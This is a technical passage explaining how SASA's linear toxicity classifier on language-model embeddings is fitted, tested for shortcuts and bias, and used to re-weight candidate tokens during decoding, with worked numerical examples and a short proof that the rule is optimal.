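SASA's formula classifies texts correctly more often than the difference of means does. Each group's average lies 1 unit from the formula's boundary, and the margins within a group have a standard deviation of 1, so the chance that a text falls on the correct side is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below 1, or 84.1%. For the difference of means, each average is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 standard deviations from the boundary, which gives 81.4%.

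### When one group is larger

The midpoint is the best place for the boundary only if the two groups are equally common. Otherwise the log odds that a text is non-toxic are

2wᵀ(g − b) + log(N₁/N₂)

SASA's data have about 2.35 non-toxic comments for every toxic one, so the extra term is 0.85. In the two-coordinate example, this term would move the boundary from a margin of 0 to −0.43, and the text at −0.5 would have a 54% chance of being toxic, down from 73%. Overall accuracy would rise from 84.1% to 86.1%, but the classifier would correctly classify only 72% of the toxic texts.

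Ko and colleagues keep the midpoint. This is sensible for a reward, because the proportion of toxic texts among news comments is a poor guide to how often the steered model will produce them. The boundary's position doesn't affect SASA's re-weighting, which depends only on the differences between the candidates' margins, but it matters to anyone who wants to reject texts with negative margins.

### Difference of means and logistic regression

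The difference of means is the special case of SASA's formula in which the embeddings vary equally in every direction. It requires estimating only the two averages, so it works with relatively few texts. But it also uses coordinates that add more noise than information, like the first one in the example.

Logistic regression makes a weaker assumption than either, that the log odds are a linear function of the embedding. It chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, it reaches the same direction as SASA's formula but needs somewhat more data to do so. It does better when the groups aren't Gaussian. SASA's toxic group probably isn't, because its mildly objectionable comments far outnumber the vicious ones.

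A case with one coordinate shows why. Suppose the non-toxic texts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Among the toxic texts, 90% are mild, with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, and 10% are vicious, with values around −10. The vicious texts lower the toxic mean to −1, which moves the boundary, the midpoint between the two class means, from 1 to 0.5. The share of mild toxic texts that are misclassified rises from 16% to 31%, even though the vicious texts were already easy to classify. Logistic regression would leave the boundary near 1, because it gives almost no weight to texts that are already far on the correct side. With many coordinates, extreme texts can also tilt the boundary, which makes the ranking worse too.

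Both methods take very little compute compared with embedding the comments, so compute isn't a good reason to choose between them. One pass of logistic regression over two million stored embeddings takes about as much arithmetic as Llama-2-7b needs for two or three tokens, and the outer products for Σ take about as much as it needs for 5,000. The closed form is more convenient because it needs only the running sums and has no training settings to tune, whereas logistic regression needs several passes over the embeddings themselves.

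The classifier also needs a penalty on large weights. When there are fewer texts than coordinates, a linear boundary can nearly always separate the training texts perfectly, and without a penalty the weights grow without limit. Di Cicco had 444 examples with 2,560 coordinates each. He rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, kept enough principal components (the directions of greatest variation) to cover 95% of the variance, and fitted a penalised logistic regression to those components. The procedure most often selected the strongest penalty available, and the classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.881 on new tasks. Anyone who rescales the coordinates this way has to divide each weight by the same factor as its coordinate afterwards, or apply the same scaling to every embedding during generation.

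Di Cicco also checked whether the classifier was relying on prompt length, which alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. He estimated how each coordinate changes with length, subtracted that part and fitted the classifier again, and the AUROC fell to 0.842. A toxicity classifier could also rely on length if rude comments tend to be shorter. SASA's candidates at any one step all have the same number of tokens, so the effect of length would largely cancel out between them, but it wouldn't between complete answers of different lengths.

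The weights are hard to interpret, whichever method produces them. In the example, the first coordinate has a weight of 0 even though the groups differ on it. Multiplying w by Σ recovers half the difference between the averages, (1, 1). Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, explain that a linear classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they may not point from one group to the other. To change hidden states, they used a direction computed from averages instead of the classifier weights. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that the direction best at detecting an attribute was usually not the best one to add to a hidden state. A reward that only scores text needs the direction that is best at detection.

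### Fitting to preference pairs

When people have compared two answers to the same prompt, Ko and colleagues subtract the embedding of the less preferred answer from that of the preferred one. With μ as the average of these differences and Σ as their covariance, the weights are

w = Σ⁻¹μ

The classifier then predicts that people will prefer the first of two new answers if wᵀ(g₁ − g₂) is positive. A single answer gets the score wᵀg, which is enough to rank answers. Subtracting the embeddings removes whatever the prompt contributes equally to both.

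This is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models on human preferences. It gives every answer a reward r and sets the probability that people prefer the first answer to

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the reward is a linear function of a stored embedding, r = wᵀg, then r₁ − r₂ equals wᵀ(g₁ − g₂). Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to frozen embeddings is therefore logistic regression on the embedding differences, without a constant term.

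Ko and colleagues' formula reaches the same direction by assuming that the differences are Gaussian. Their average is μ when the preferred answer comes first and −μ when it comes second. By the same algebra as before, the log odds that the first answer is the preferred one are 2μᵀΣ⁻¹(g₁ − g₂), which is a Bradley-Terry model with weights 2Σ⁻¹μ. For example, if μ is (1, 1) and Σ is the matrix from the worked example, w is again (0, 1). An answer whose second coordinate is 0.5 higher than its rival's would have log odds of 1, or a 73% chance of being preferred. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking, but the probability would be wrong without it.

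The tradeoff between the two methods is the same as with single texts. The closed form needs only running sums of the differences, while logistic regression relies less on the differences being Gaussian.

### How many texts the covariance needs

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries (4,096 × 4,097 / 2). Small errors in these entries can become large errors in the inverse, because Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions in which the texts seem to vary least. A small sample is also most likely to understate the variation in those directions.

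The table uses a standard approximation to show how much this matters. The calculation assumes 4,096 coordinates and two Gaussian groups of equal size, with averages far enough apart that a perfect fit would be right 84.1% of the time. It also assumes the same spread in every direction, which is the ideal case for the difference of means.

| Labelled texts | SASA's formula | Difference of means |
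|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | no inverse | 67% |
| 5,000 | 62% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 82% | 83% |
| 500,000 | 84% | 84% |

At 5,000 texts Σ has an inverse, but it is so inaccurate that ignoring the covariance gives much better results. With real embeddings the difference of means would level off lower, as it did in the two-coordinate example, and SASA's formula would eventually overtake it. The table also fits the plateau that Ko and colleagues found at around 500,000 comments. A developer with a few thousand labelled texts shouldn't use the plain formula with a model of this size.

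### What to do when the covariance has no inverse

IBM's 100-comment demonstration is an extreme case. Subtracting the two averages leaves the 100 comments with at most 98 independent directions of variation. The estimated Σ therefore has zero variance in at least 670 of the 768 directions and has no inverse.

The two usual remedies are shrinkage and the pseudo-inverse. Shrinkage adds the same positive number λ to every variance, using (Σ + λI)⁻¹ in place of Σ⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a small one gives approximately the original formula. The pseudo-inverse inverts the variances above some cutoff and ignores directions with less variance.

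They can give quite different classifiers. Suppose a small sample gives the covariance estimate [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has variance 2 in the direction (1, 1) and zero in the direction (1, −1). Suppose also that half the difference between the averages is (1.2, 0.8). This is the sum of (1, 1) in the first direction and (0.2, −0.2) in the second.

- The pseudo-inverse divides the first part by 2 and drops the second, so the weights are (0.5, 0.5).
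- Shrinkage with λ = 1 divides the first part by 3 and the second by 1, so the weights are about (0.53, 0.13).
- Shrinkage with λ = 0.001 divides the second part by 0.001, so the weights are about (200, −200).

The last classifier depends almost entirely on the direction in which the sample happened to show no variation. It separates the training texts perfectly, but there is no reason to trust it on new ones. Sadeghi and Becker note that when Σ has no inverse, reducing λ towards zero gives this kind of solution, not Fisher's discriminant.

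They measure λ in multiples of the average variance per coordinate, which makes it comparable between models. The average variance itself is a good starting value, but the best multiple depends on the sample size, so it helps to try several on held-out texts. When Σ is already accurate, shrinkage makes the classifier less accurate. In the worked example, where the average variance is 1.5, setting λ to 1.5 lowers the accuracy from 84.1% to 82.5%.

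IBM's code uses a pseudo-inverse without shrinkage. It splits Σ into its principal directions, drops those with a variance of 0.000001 or less and inverts the rest. With 100 comments, the classifier can use at most 98 of GPT-2's 768 directions if the cutoff works as intended. A rough calculation under the same assumptions as the table, with 50 texts in each group, gives this classifier an accuracy of about 55%, compared with 63% for the difference of means. GPT-2's embeddings don't vary equally in every direction, so the real figures will differ, but the demonstration's classifier may be only slightly better than chance.

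The fixed cutoff is also risky. In single precision, rounding errors typically turn a variance of zero into about a ten-millionth of the largest variance. If the largest variance is above about 10, these false variances can exceed the cutoff, and the code would then keep them and divide by them, with the same result as the tiny λ above. Defining the cutoff as a fraction of the largest variance would avoid this.

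The code already computes the variance in each principal direction, so switching to shrinkage only requires keeping all the directions and dividing by each variance plus λ. Anyone fitting to part of the data should also shuffle the comments first, because the code takes them from the start of the file.

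## Testing the classifier before using it as a reward

Held-out comments are finished text written by people, so good accuracy on them doesn't show that SASA's classifier works on a language model's unfinished sentences. Checking this takes several more tests, most of which need a few hundred labelled texts and no refitting of the classifier.

### Held-out comments

The basic measure is how well the margin ranks comments that played no part in the fit, as given by the AUROC. If the margins in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is

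Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, d was 2, so the classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 as well as an accuracy of 84.1%. An AUROC of about 0.9 has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 if it comes from 100 comments of each kind, and 0.02 with 500 of each.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when one class is much larger than the other. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) reports 91% validation accuracy for a linear toxicity classifier on the hidden states of GPT-2 Large. But 90.4% of the comments in its data are non-toxic, so labeling every comment non-toxic would probably have been almost as accurate.

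An overall AUROC can also hide a failure on a rare kind of toxicity. In Civil Comments, about one in 34 toxic comments is a threat. If a classifier ranked threats no better than chance but had an AUROC of 0.95 on the other toxic comments, its overall AUROC would still be 0.94. Computing the AUROC separately for threats, insults and identity attacks, each against the same harmless comments, would reveal such a failure.

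### The model's own outputs

Repeating the measurement on text written by the steered model shows how much the change of author affects the result. Few continuations of ordinary prompts are toxic, so the developer needs prompts that produce more toxic text. Singh and colleagues used prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings. People should label at least some of the continuations, because an existing toxicity classifier may make the same errors as the one being tested.

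SASA only compares continuations of the same text, so the test should measure the share of correctly ordered pairs in which both continuations come from the same prompt. Suppose a heated prompt gives 60 toxic and 40 harmless continuations, and a mild one gives 10 toxic and 90 harmless. A classifier that recognised only the prompt, and gave all continuations of a prompt the same score, would have an overall AUROC of 0.77. But its AUROC within each prompt would be 0.5, so it would be useless for steering.

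Some loss of accuracy on a new dataset is normal. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to penalise image descriptions that mention absent objects. It scored the better of two answers higher in 82% of held-out pairs but only 68% of pairs from a new dataset, where guessing would give 50%. They had fine-tuned the network behind the reward model, so fine-tuning doesn't prevent this loss.

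### Unfinished sentences

To test unfinished text, the developer can cut the model's outputs after 5, 10 and 20 tokens and compute the AUROC at each length. This requires deciding what a label on a fragment means. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector that looks for text that is already harmful may call this safe, whereas a forecast of where the text is going should give it a high risk. The paper defines the risk of a prefix y after a prompt x as

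V(x, y) = the average harmfulness of x + y + z, over the likely continuations z

A forecast is more useful for steering, because the developer scores candidate tokens to avoid toxic endings. The developer can estimate V by letting the unsteered model finish each fragment 20 times and averaging the toxicity of the results. For 200 texts, each cut to three lengths, this takes 12,000 short continuations.

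AUROC will be lower at five tokens than on finished text, because five tokens often don't determine how a comment ends, but a value near 0.5 is a bad sign. Running the same test on RAD's reward model, which Deng and Raffel trained on prefixes, can help explain the drop. If both models drop by the same amount, the fragments are probably just ambiguous, but if only the linear classifier drops, the likely cause is that it was fitted to complete comments.

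*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. After seeing the first 30% of a response, five fine-tuned safety classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response performance, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure also summarises ranking, but it depends on how common the unsafe texts are. The classifiers also saw the prompt, which can reveal a lot, and 30% of a long answer is far more than five tokens.

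Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, are less optimistic about classifiers trained only on complete text. They argue that such classifiers stop harmful output late because they become more accurate as the response gets longer. To address this, they trained a monitor on 29,000 responses with a label for every token. In the harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 33% of the words were labeled harmful, and these were spread fairly evenly throughout. These figures support the previous section's concern about giving every prefix the whole text's label. The monitor reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of at least 0.95 after seeing an average of 18% of the tokens. It learns its own features, so the result doesn't show that a linear classifier on frozen embeddings could do the same.

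Cutting a text in the middle of a word can cause a separate error. Mañas and colleagues score text only at the ends of sentences, because their reward also depends on how well-formed the text is. SASA has to score text before a sentence ends, and its candidates at a single step may include both whole words and fragments. The developer can check for this error by cutting harmless texts both at the ends of words and in the middle of them, then comparing the average margins. If texts that end in fragments score much lower, steering will favour tokens that complete a word, whatever the word means.

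### Calibration and base rates

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Under the assumptions behind SASA's formula, and with groups of equal size, the probability that a text is non-toxic is

1 / (1 + exp(−2‖w‖ · margin))

If w has length 1, a margin of 1 means the classifier predicts an 88% probability that the text is non-toxic, and a margin of 2 means 98%. Grouping the model's outputs by predicted probability and counting the non-toxic ones in each group shows whether these predictions are accurate. If only 70% of the texts with predictions near 88% are non-toxic, the classifier is overconfident. A logistic regression with the margin as its only input corrects this by fitting a slope and an intercept, which takes only a few hundred labelled outputs. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, but it matters in SASA, where a wrong slope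 acts like a wrong steering strength.

A threshold calibrated on one dataset often fails on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted linear classifiers to recognise harmful requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Thresholds set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, depending on the model.

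Even a correct threshold gives many false alarms when toxic text is rare. Take a classifier that catches 90% of toxic continuations (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of harmless ones (its specificity), and suppose that 2% of continuations are toxic. Out of 1,000 continuations:

- 20 are toxic, and the classifier flags 18 of them.
- 980 are harmless, and the classifier flags 98 of them.

The classifier flags 116 continuations (11.6%), but only 18 of those flags, about 16%, are correct. On a test set that was 30% toxic, like SASA's training data, 79% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. When only 2% of continuations are toxic, its specificity would have to rise to about 98% for half its flags to be correct.

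SASA adjusts probabilities instead of flagging text, but the proportion of harmless text still matters in testing. If 98% of continuations are harmless, most of the reward's influence falls on text that needed no correction. The developer should therefore measure false alarms on outputs from ordinary prompts as well as toxicity-prone ones.

### Identity groups

A classifier can do well overall and still treat harmless mentions of a group as toxic, for the reasons given in the section on labelling. Borkan and colleagues define three versions of the AUROC to detect this, each of which takes its toxic and harmless texts from different places:

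| Measure | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC | don't mention it | mention it | harmless mentions look toxic |
| BNSP AUC | mention it | don't mention it | toxic mentions look harmless |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic and the background is every text that doesn't mention the group. The improvements for "gay" and "homosexual" in the section on labelling were in BPSN AUC.

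Borkan and colleagues also define two average equality gaps. The negative gap compares harmless texts with each other:

½ − P(a harmless background text gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless text about the group)

The positive gap does the same with toxic texts. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is ideal. They are more sensitive than the AUCs. In a simulation where a group's scores were slightly too high, all three AUCs were at least 0.99, but both gaps were 0.42.

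The gaps matter more for a reward than for a filter. A filter makes no mistake as long as harmless mentions stay below its threshold. SASA compares candidate words with each other, so if "gay" lowers the margin a little more than "tall" does, the probability of "gay" falls even when both sentences are clearly harmless. On template sentences, the harmless examples that Jigsaw added for its Perspective classifier only changed the negative gap for "gay" from 0.48 to 0.47. A harmless sentence with the word still scored as more toxic than a harmless one without it about 97% of the time. A direct check is to put different identity words into the same harmless sentence and compare the margins.

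These five measures don't detect when one group's scores are more spread out than another's if the averages are the same and the scores of toxic and harmless texts still don't overlap.

*HateXplain* (2020) combines the AUCs for several groups with a power mean, which raises each AUC to the power p, averages these values and takes the p-th root. A negative p gives more weight to the groups with the lowest AUCs. For example, with three groups at 0.95 and one at 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.86, but the power mean with p = −5 is 0.75.

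### Shuffled labels

Refitting the classifier with randomly shuffled labels tests the procedure itself. The embeddings then contain no information about the labels, so the held-out AUROC should be 0.5 on average. With 200 texts in each test group, the AUROC from a single run will usually fall between 0.44 and 0.56, so it helps to repeat the shuffle at least 20 times.

An above-chance average on shuffled labels means that information is leaking from the test data. One cause is the same comment appearing in both the training and test data. The shuffled labels reveal this only if identical texts get identical labels. Another cause is choosing the layer by its test score. With 32 layers and 200 test texts in each group, the best layer could average up to 0.56 on shuffled labels by luck.

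This control can't detect a shortcut such as swearing, because shuffling destroys the connection between swear words and the label too.

### Swear words, length and topic

The simplest check for shortcuts is to fit a second classifier that uses only the words, such as a logistic regression on word counts, with the same training and test texts. If it does as well as the classifier on hidden states, the embeddings may be adding little beyond a list of bad words. When Cho and colleagues compared their single toxicity vector with GPT-2's vectors for individual tokens, the six closest tokens were all obscenities.

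For swear words, the developer can reuse the BPSN measure with "contains a swear word" as the group. It gives the probability that a toxic comment without swearing scores as more toxic than friendly swearing. A value below 0.5 means the reward mostly discourages swearing and fails to discourage polite contempt. To find which words are responsible, the developer can remove one word at a time and recompute the margin, as Singh and colleagues did to label toxic tokens.

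Di Cicco's correction for text length, described in the previous section, also works for toxicity. He found that a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression with length as the only input, so a simple baseline seems adequate.

If comments on the same article are in both the training and the test data, the classifier can score well by learning that a certain subject attracts abuse. Holding out whole articles prevents this. Tsatsos similarly tested each classifier only on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

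### Evidence on new kinds of text

The strongest evidence that these classifiers depend on shortcuts comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They fitted linear classifiers to the last layer's hidden state at the last token, as SASA does, to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the collections used for training, but fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two new collections of harmful requests. For example, the accuracy of a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on one and 41.7% on the other. Using larger models, or the first or middle layer, did not improve the results.

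Two further experiments suggest that the Llama classifier had learned the phrasing of the harmful collection. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate on the original collections, so wording alone was nearly enough to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content and kept the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The Llama classifier labeled only 21% of these harmless requests as harmless, but 96% after a language model reworded them.

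These figures exaggerate the problem for a reward. Each new collection contained only harmful requests, so accuracy there is the share of requests that fall on the harmful side of a fixed threshold. A uniform shift in the margins can lower that share sharply without changing the ranking. Wang and colleagues don't report the AUROC, which would distinguish such a shift from a worse ranking.

Tsatsos finds a smaller but real loss in ranking when harmless prompts sound dangerous. His XSTest prompts include questions about killing a Python process and killing a person, so alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, where they had to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous, their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for text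 alone. At their default threshold, they flagged 29–42% of the harmless but alarming prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

The training data plausibly explain the better result, although the two studies differ in ways that make a direct comparison unreliable. A classifier could predict the label from the wording in Wang and colleagues' collections, but XSTest's design makes that much harder.

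Classifiers transfer better between related models than between kinds of text. Tsatsos fitted them to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained on another model's reasoning and one trained to follow instructions. The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, so comparing directions can't replace testing the classifier on the new model. The threshold also needs to be checked again, because the same classifiers flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the models trained on reasoning.

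These findings concern requests to a chatbot. Toxic language depends more on the words themselves, so a word-based shortcut may be less of a problem for detecting it, but neither study tested that.

### One direction or several

Cho and colleagues' method, domain-adaptive toxicity probe vector intervention (DAPI; Findings of ACL, 2025), addresses failures on rare categories of toxicity. They fitted separate vectors for insults, obscenity, identity attacks and threats, plus one for other toxic comments. At each token, DAPI picks the vector most similar to the average hidden state and subtracts a multiple of it from the last hidden state. If no vector has a positive similarity, DAPI changes nothing.

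The table gives the average toxicity of GPT-2 continuations, as scored by Perspective from 0 to 1, for prompts grouped by their main kind of toxicity:

| Category | Training comments | Unsteered | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obscenity | 8,449 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Insults | 7,877 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Identity attacks | 1,405 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Threats | 478 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

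The single vector was less effective on the rare categories, reducing identity attacks by 32% and threats by 41%, compared with 47–48% for the common ones. Cho and colleagues overstate this when they conclude that it failed on the rare categories. Imbalance in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because using several vectors also helped greatly with insults, which had many training examples. Some of the gain may come from the rule for when to leave the text alone.

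The vector for uncategorised toxicity was essential. With only the vectors for the four named categories, overall toxicity was 0.27, worse than the 0.22 with the single vector. Someone building a reward could likewise fit one classifier per category and use the lowest margin as the reward, as long as one classifier covers everything that fits no category.

### More data or a richer classifier

Adding data is the right fix when the classifier fails on a kind of text missing from its training data, such as fragments, the model's own outputs, harmless mentions of a group or friendly swearing. With SASA's formula, this takes little computation because it only requires adding the new embeddings to the running sums. Rare categories need either more examples or more weight.

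If the classifier fails on one kind of text, such as 5-token fragments, the developer can test whether more data would help by fitting a new classifier to only that kind, with many more examples than the embedding has coordinates. If the new classifier gets a good held-out AUROC, the embeddings contain the information and the original training data were too narrow. If the AUROC stays low, more data of that kind won't help, and the developer can try another layer or a richer classifier. If each kind of text works separately but adding one to the training data worsens the results on another, a single direction can't fit both, which is a reason to use several vectors.

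A linear classifier cannot learn some patterns. Suppose insults are toxic when serious but not when friends are joking, while praise is harmless when serious but toxic when mocking. If one coordinate represents insult or praise and another represents serious or not, the toxic cases lie at two opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the harmless cases at the other two. A small neural network on top of the embedding can separate them if the training data include all four cases.

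Without such data, a more complex classifier doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues replaced their linear classifier with a small neural network, and it did about as badly on the harmless requests with harmful phrasing. When they asked the same language models directly whether a request was safe, the answers were 96.5–100% correct, including on the two collections where the classifiers had failed. The models could evidently detect harm that the classifiers missed. But using their answers as a reward would mean querying a model about every candidate, which would lose most of the efficiency of a linear score.

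## Steering the choice of each token

A classifier that passes these tests can guide the model while it writes, by re-weighting the candidates for each next token.

### One step of SASA

1. The model computes its logits, and top-p sampling picks the candidates. Ko and colleagues score only these, because scoring the whole vocabulary would mean running the model once for each of tens of thousands of tokens.
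2. The program appends each candidate to the text and runs the model one position further. The last layer's hidden state at that position is the candidate's embedding.
3. The classifier turns each embedding into a margin.
4. A softmax over the margins gives π_m, a set of positive numbers that add up to 1.
5. The program draws the next token from

softmax(logit + β · π_m)

Adding a number to a token's logit multiplies its probability by the exponential of that number, before rescaling. The last operation therefore multiplies each candidate's original probability by exp(β·π_m) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

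Suppose top-p has left three candidates and β is 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Margin | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| π_m | 0.078 | 0.348 | 0.574 |
| exp(10·π_m) | 2.2 | 32.5 | 311 |
| New probability | 3% | 23% | 74% |

The token that was most likely is now the least likely. C's π_m is only 0.226 higher than B's, but at β = 10 that difference multiplies the odds of choosing C over B by 9.6.

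### Only differences between candidates count

Descriptions of SASA often say that it penalises tokens on the toxic side of the boundary, and Ko and colleagues' talk of steering away from a "toxic subspace" invites that reading. The formula does something else. The margin of candidate i is (wᵀg_i − wᵀb)/‖w‖, and the part with the threshold, c = wᵀb/‖w‖, is the same for every candidate. In the softmax it cancels:

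exp(wᵀg_i/‖w‖ − c) / Σ_j exp(wᵀg_j/‖w‖ − c) = exp(wᵀg_i/‖w‖) / Σ_j exp(wᵀg_j/‖w‖)

If we subtract 2 from each margin in the example, all three candidates lie on the toxic side, and the new probabilities are still 3%, 23% and 74%. If we add 5 instead, all three are well inside the harmless region, and A still falls from 60% to 3%. SASA favours the least toxic candidate even when all of them are harmless.

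To leave harmless text alone, a developer can replace every positive margin with 0. Margins of 4, 5.5 and 6 then all become 0, so every candidate gets the same reward and the probabilities don't change. With the original margins of −1, 0.5 and 1, the new probabilities are 9%, 68% and 23%, so A still loses most of its probability while B and C keep their original ratio of three to one. This version does depend on the threshold, so the developer has to calibrate the threshold on the model's own outputs.

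In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) tested a similar idea with an external toxicity classifier and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An always-on version penalised every candidate in proportion to its toxicity, while a thresholded version penalised only toxicity above the level that the user had accepted in earlier answers. The always-on version could affect the output on about 78% of prompts and the thresholded version on about 13%. Over all prompts, the always-on version brought the text closer to the users' accepted levels, cutting the average error by 21%, compared with 15% for the thresholded version. On the prompts that each version could affect, the thresholded version cut the error more (34% against 23%), but its figure comes from only 78 prompts.

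### Why the rule is optimal

Ko and colleagues prove that SASA's rule strikes the best balance between a high reward and closeness to the original model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q_i is the unsteered probability of candidate i and p_i its new probability, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise, with π_i short for candidate i's π_m, is

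J(p) = Σ p_i π_i − (1/β) · KL(p‖q)

Ko and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, but there is a shorter route. Write SASA's distribution as

p*_i = q_i exp(βπ_i) / Z, with Z = Σ q_j exp(βπ_j)

Taking logarithms gives βπ_i = log(p*_i / q_i) + log Z. Substituting this into J makes the q_i cancel:

J(p) = (1/β) · [log Z − KL(p‖p*)]

Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is never negative. J therefore reaches its maximum only when p equals p*.

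The three-candidate example confirms it:

| Distribution over A, B, C | Expected π_m | KL | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsteered (60%, 30%, 10%) | 0.209 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Always C | 0.574 | 2.30 | 0.344 |
| SASA (3%, 23%, 74%) | 0.507 | 1.32 | 0.374 |

*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for a system that recommends content on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. Its β multiplies the KL term, so a larger β means weaker steering. It helps to check how each method defines β before copying a value from one to another.

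The proof covers only a single step and takes the reward of each candidate as given, so it doesn't show that the finished text has the best balance of reward and fluency.

It also applies to π_m rather than the margin, although Ko and colleagues call the reward term "expected margin". The difference matters when one candidate is far better than the rest. With margins of 5, −1 and −5, π_m is 0.997, 0.002 and 0.00005. At β = 10, the π_m term changes the odds between the mildly toxic candidate (−1) and the very toxic one (−5) by only about 2%. Maximising the expected margin would require softmax(logit + β · margin), which would separate the two sharply.

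### When temperature leaves nothing to steer

SASA can only redistribute probability among the candidates it scores, so the order of temperature, top-p and the reward makes a large difference. Ko and colleagues apply top-p to the original logits and modify only the values that remain, which puts the filter before the reward. They note that RAD uses the same shortcut. The source code in IBM's *RAD*, the documentation for that method in the AI Steerability 360 library, applies temperature first, then top-k or top-p, then the repetition penalty, and finally the reward. (Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.) SASA probably uses the same order.

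Here is the example again with that order, top-p at 0.95 and β at 10:

| Temperature | Candidates left | New probabilities |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3%, 23%, 74% |
| 0.6 | A, B | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| 0.1 | A | 100% |

A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, which gives A a probability of 99.9%. Top-p then keeps only A. The softmax of a single margin is always 1, so β has no effect. Even at a temperature of 0.6, the setting in IBM's SASA notebook, top-p removes C, the candidate with the highest margin.

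This would explain why researchers who re-ran SASA in 2026 did not reproduce its gains at low temperature. But the explanation is inferred from the arithmetic and RAD's code, not from an experiment.

If the explanation is right, the program can fix the problem by choosing the candidates at a temperature of 1, adding the reward and applying the low temperature last. In the example, this gives C a probability of more than 99.99%. Using top-k instead of top-p also keeps alternatives available. Coroi always picks the highest-scoring token, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, and the steering still works because the program first re-scores the 20 most likely candidates. But temperature still matters with top-k. If the program divides the logits by 0.1 before adding the reward, β must exceed about 26 for B to overtake A.

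IBM's code for RAD may also apply the temperature and top-p settings twice. It applies them before adding the reward, then passes them to the standard generation routine, and recent versions of that routine would apply them again. At a temperature of 0.6, the original logits would then be divided by 0.36 in total and the reward by 0.6. Any implementation can be tested for this by setting β to 0 and fixing the random seed, which should give exactly the same output as ordinary decoding.

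### Scoring unfinished text

In the "I wish you" example, suppose the only two candidates are "would" and "weren't", which are equally likely and have margins of 1 and 0.5. Suppose also that 40% of the model's continuations after "would" turn out toxic, but only 5% after "weren't". At β = 10, SASA raises the probability of "would" from 50% to 92%. If the model then continued without steering, 37% of its texts would be toxic, up from 22.5% without SASA. SASA keeps steering, so it may avoid "die" at the next step, but it has made the riskier opening more likely.

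A forecast like the one in the previous section would rank the two tokens correctly. If a harmless completion has a reward of 1 and a toxic one has a reward of 0, the expected reward is 0.60 for "would" and 0.95 for "weren't".

There is also an exact rule for the whole text. The proof above works just as well if each "candidate" is a complete text y with reward r(y), so the best distribution multiplies the unsteered probability of y by exp(β·r(y)). Adding up all the texts that begin with a given token shows how to choose that token:

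p(token) ∝ q(token) · E[exp(β · r(y))]

The average is over the unsteered model's completions after that token. For small β, this is nearly the same as using the expected reward. For larger β, it gives more weight to high-reward completions, which is correct because the later steps will steer towards them.

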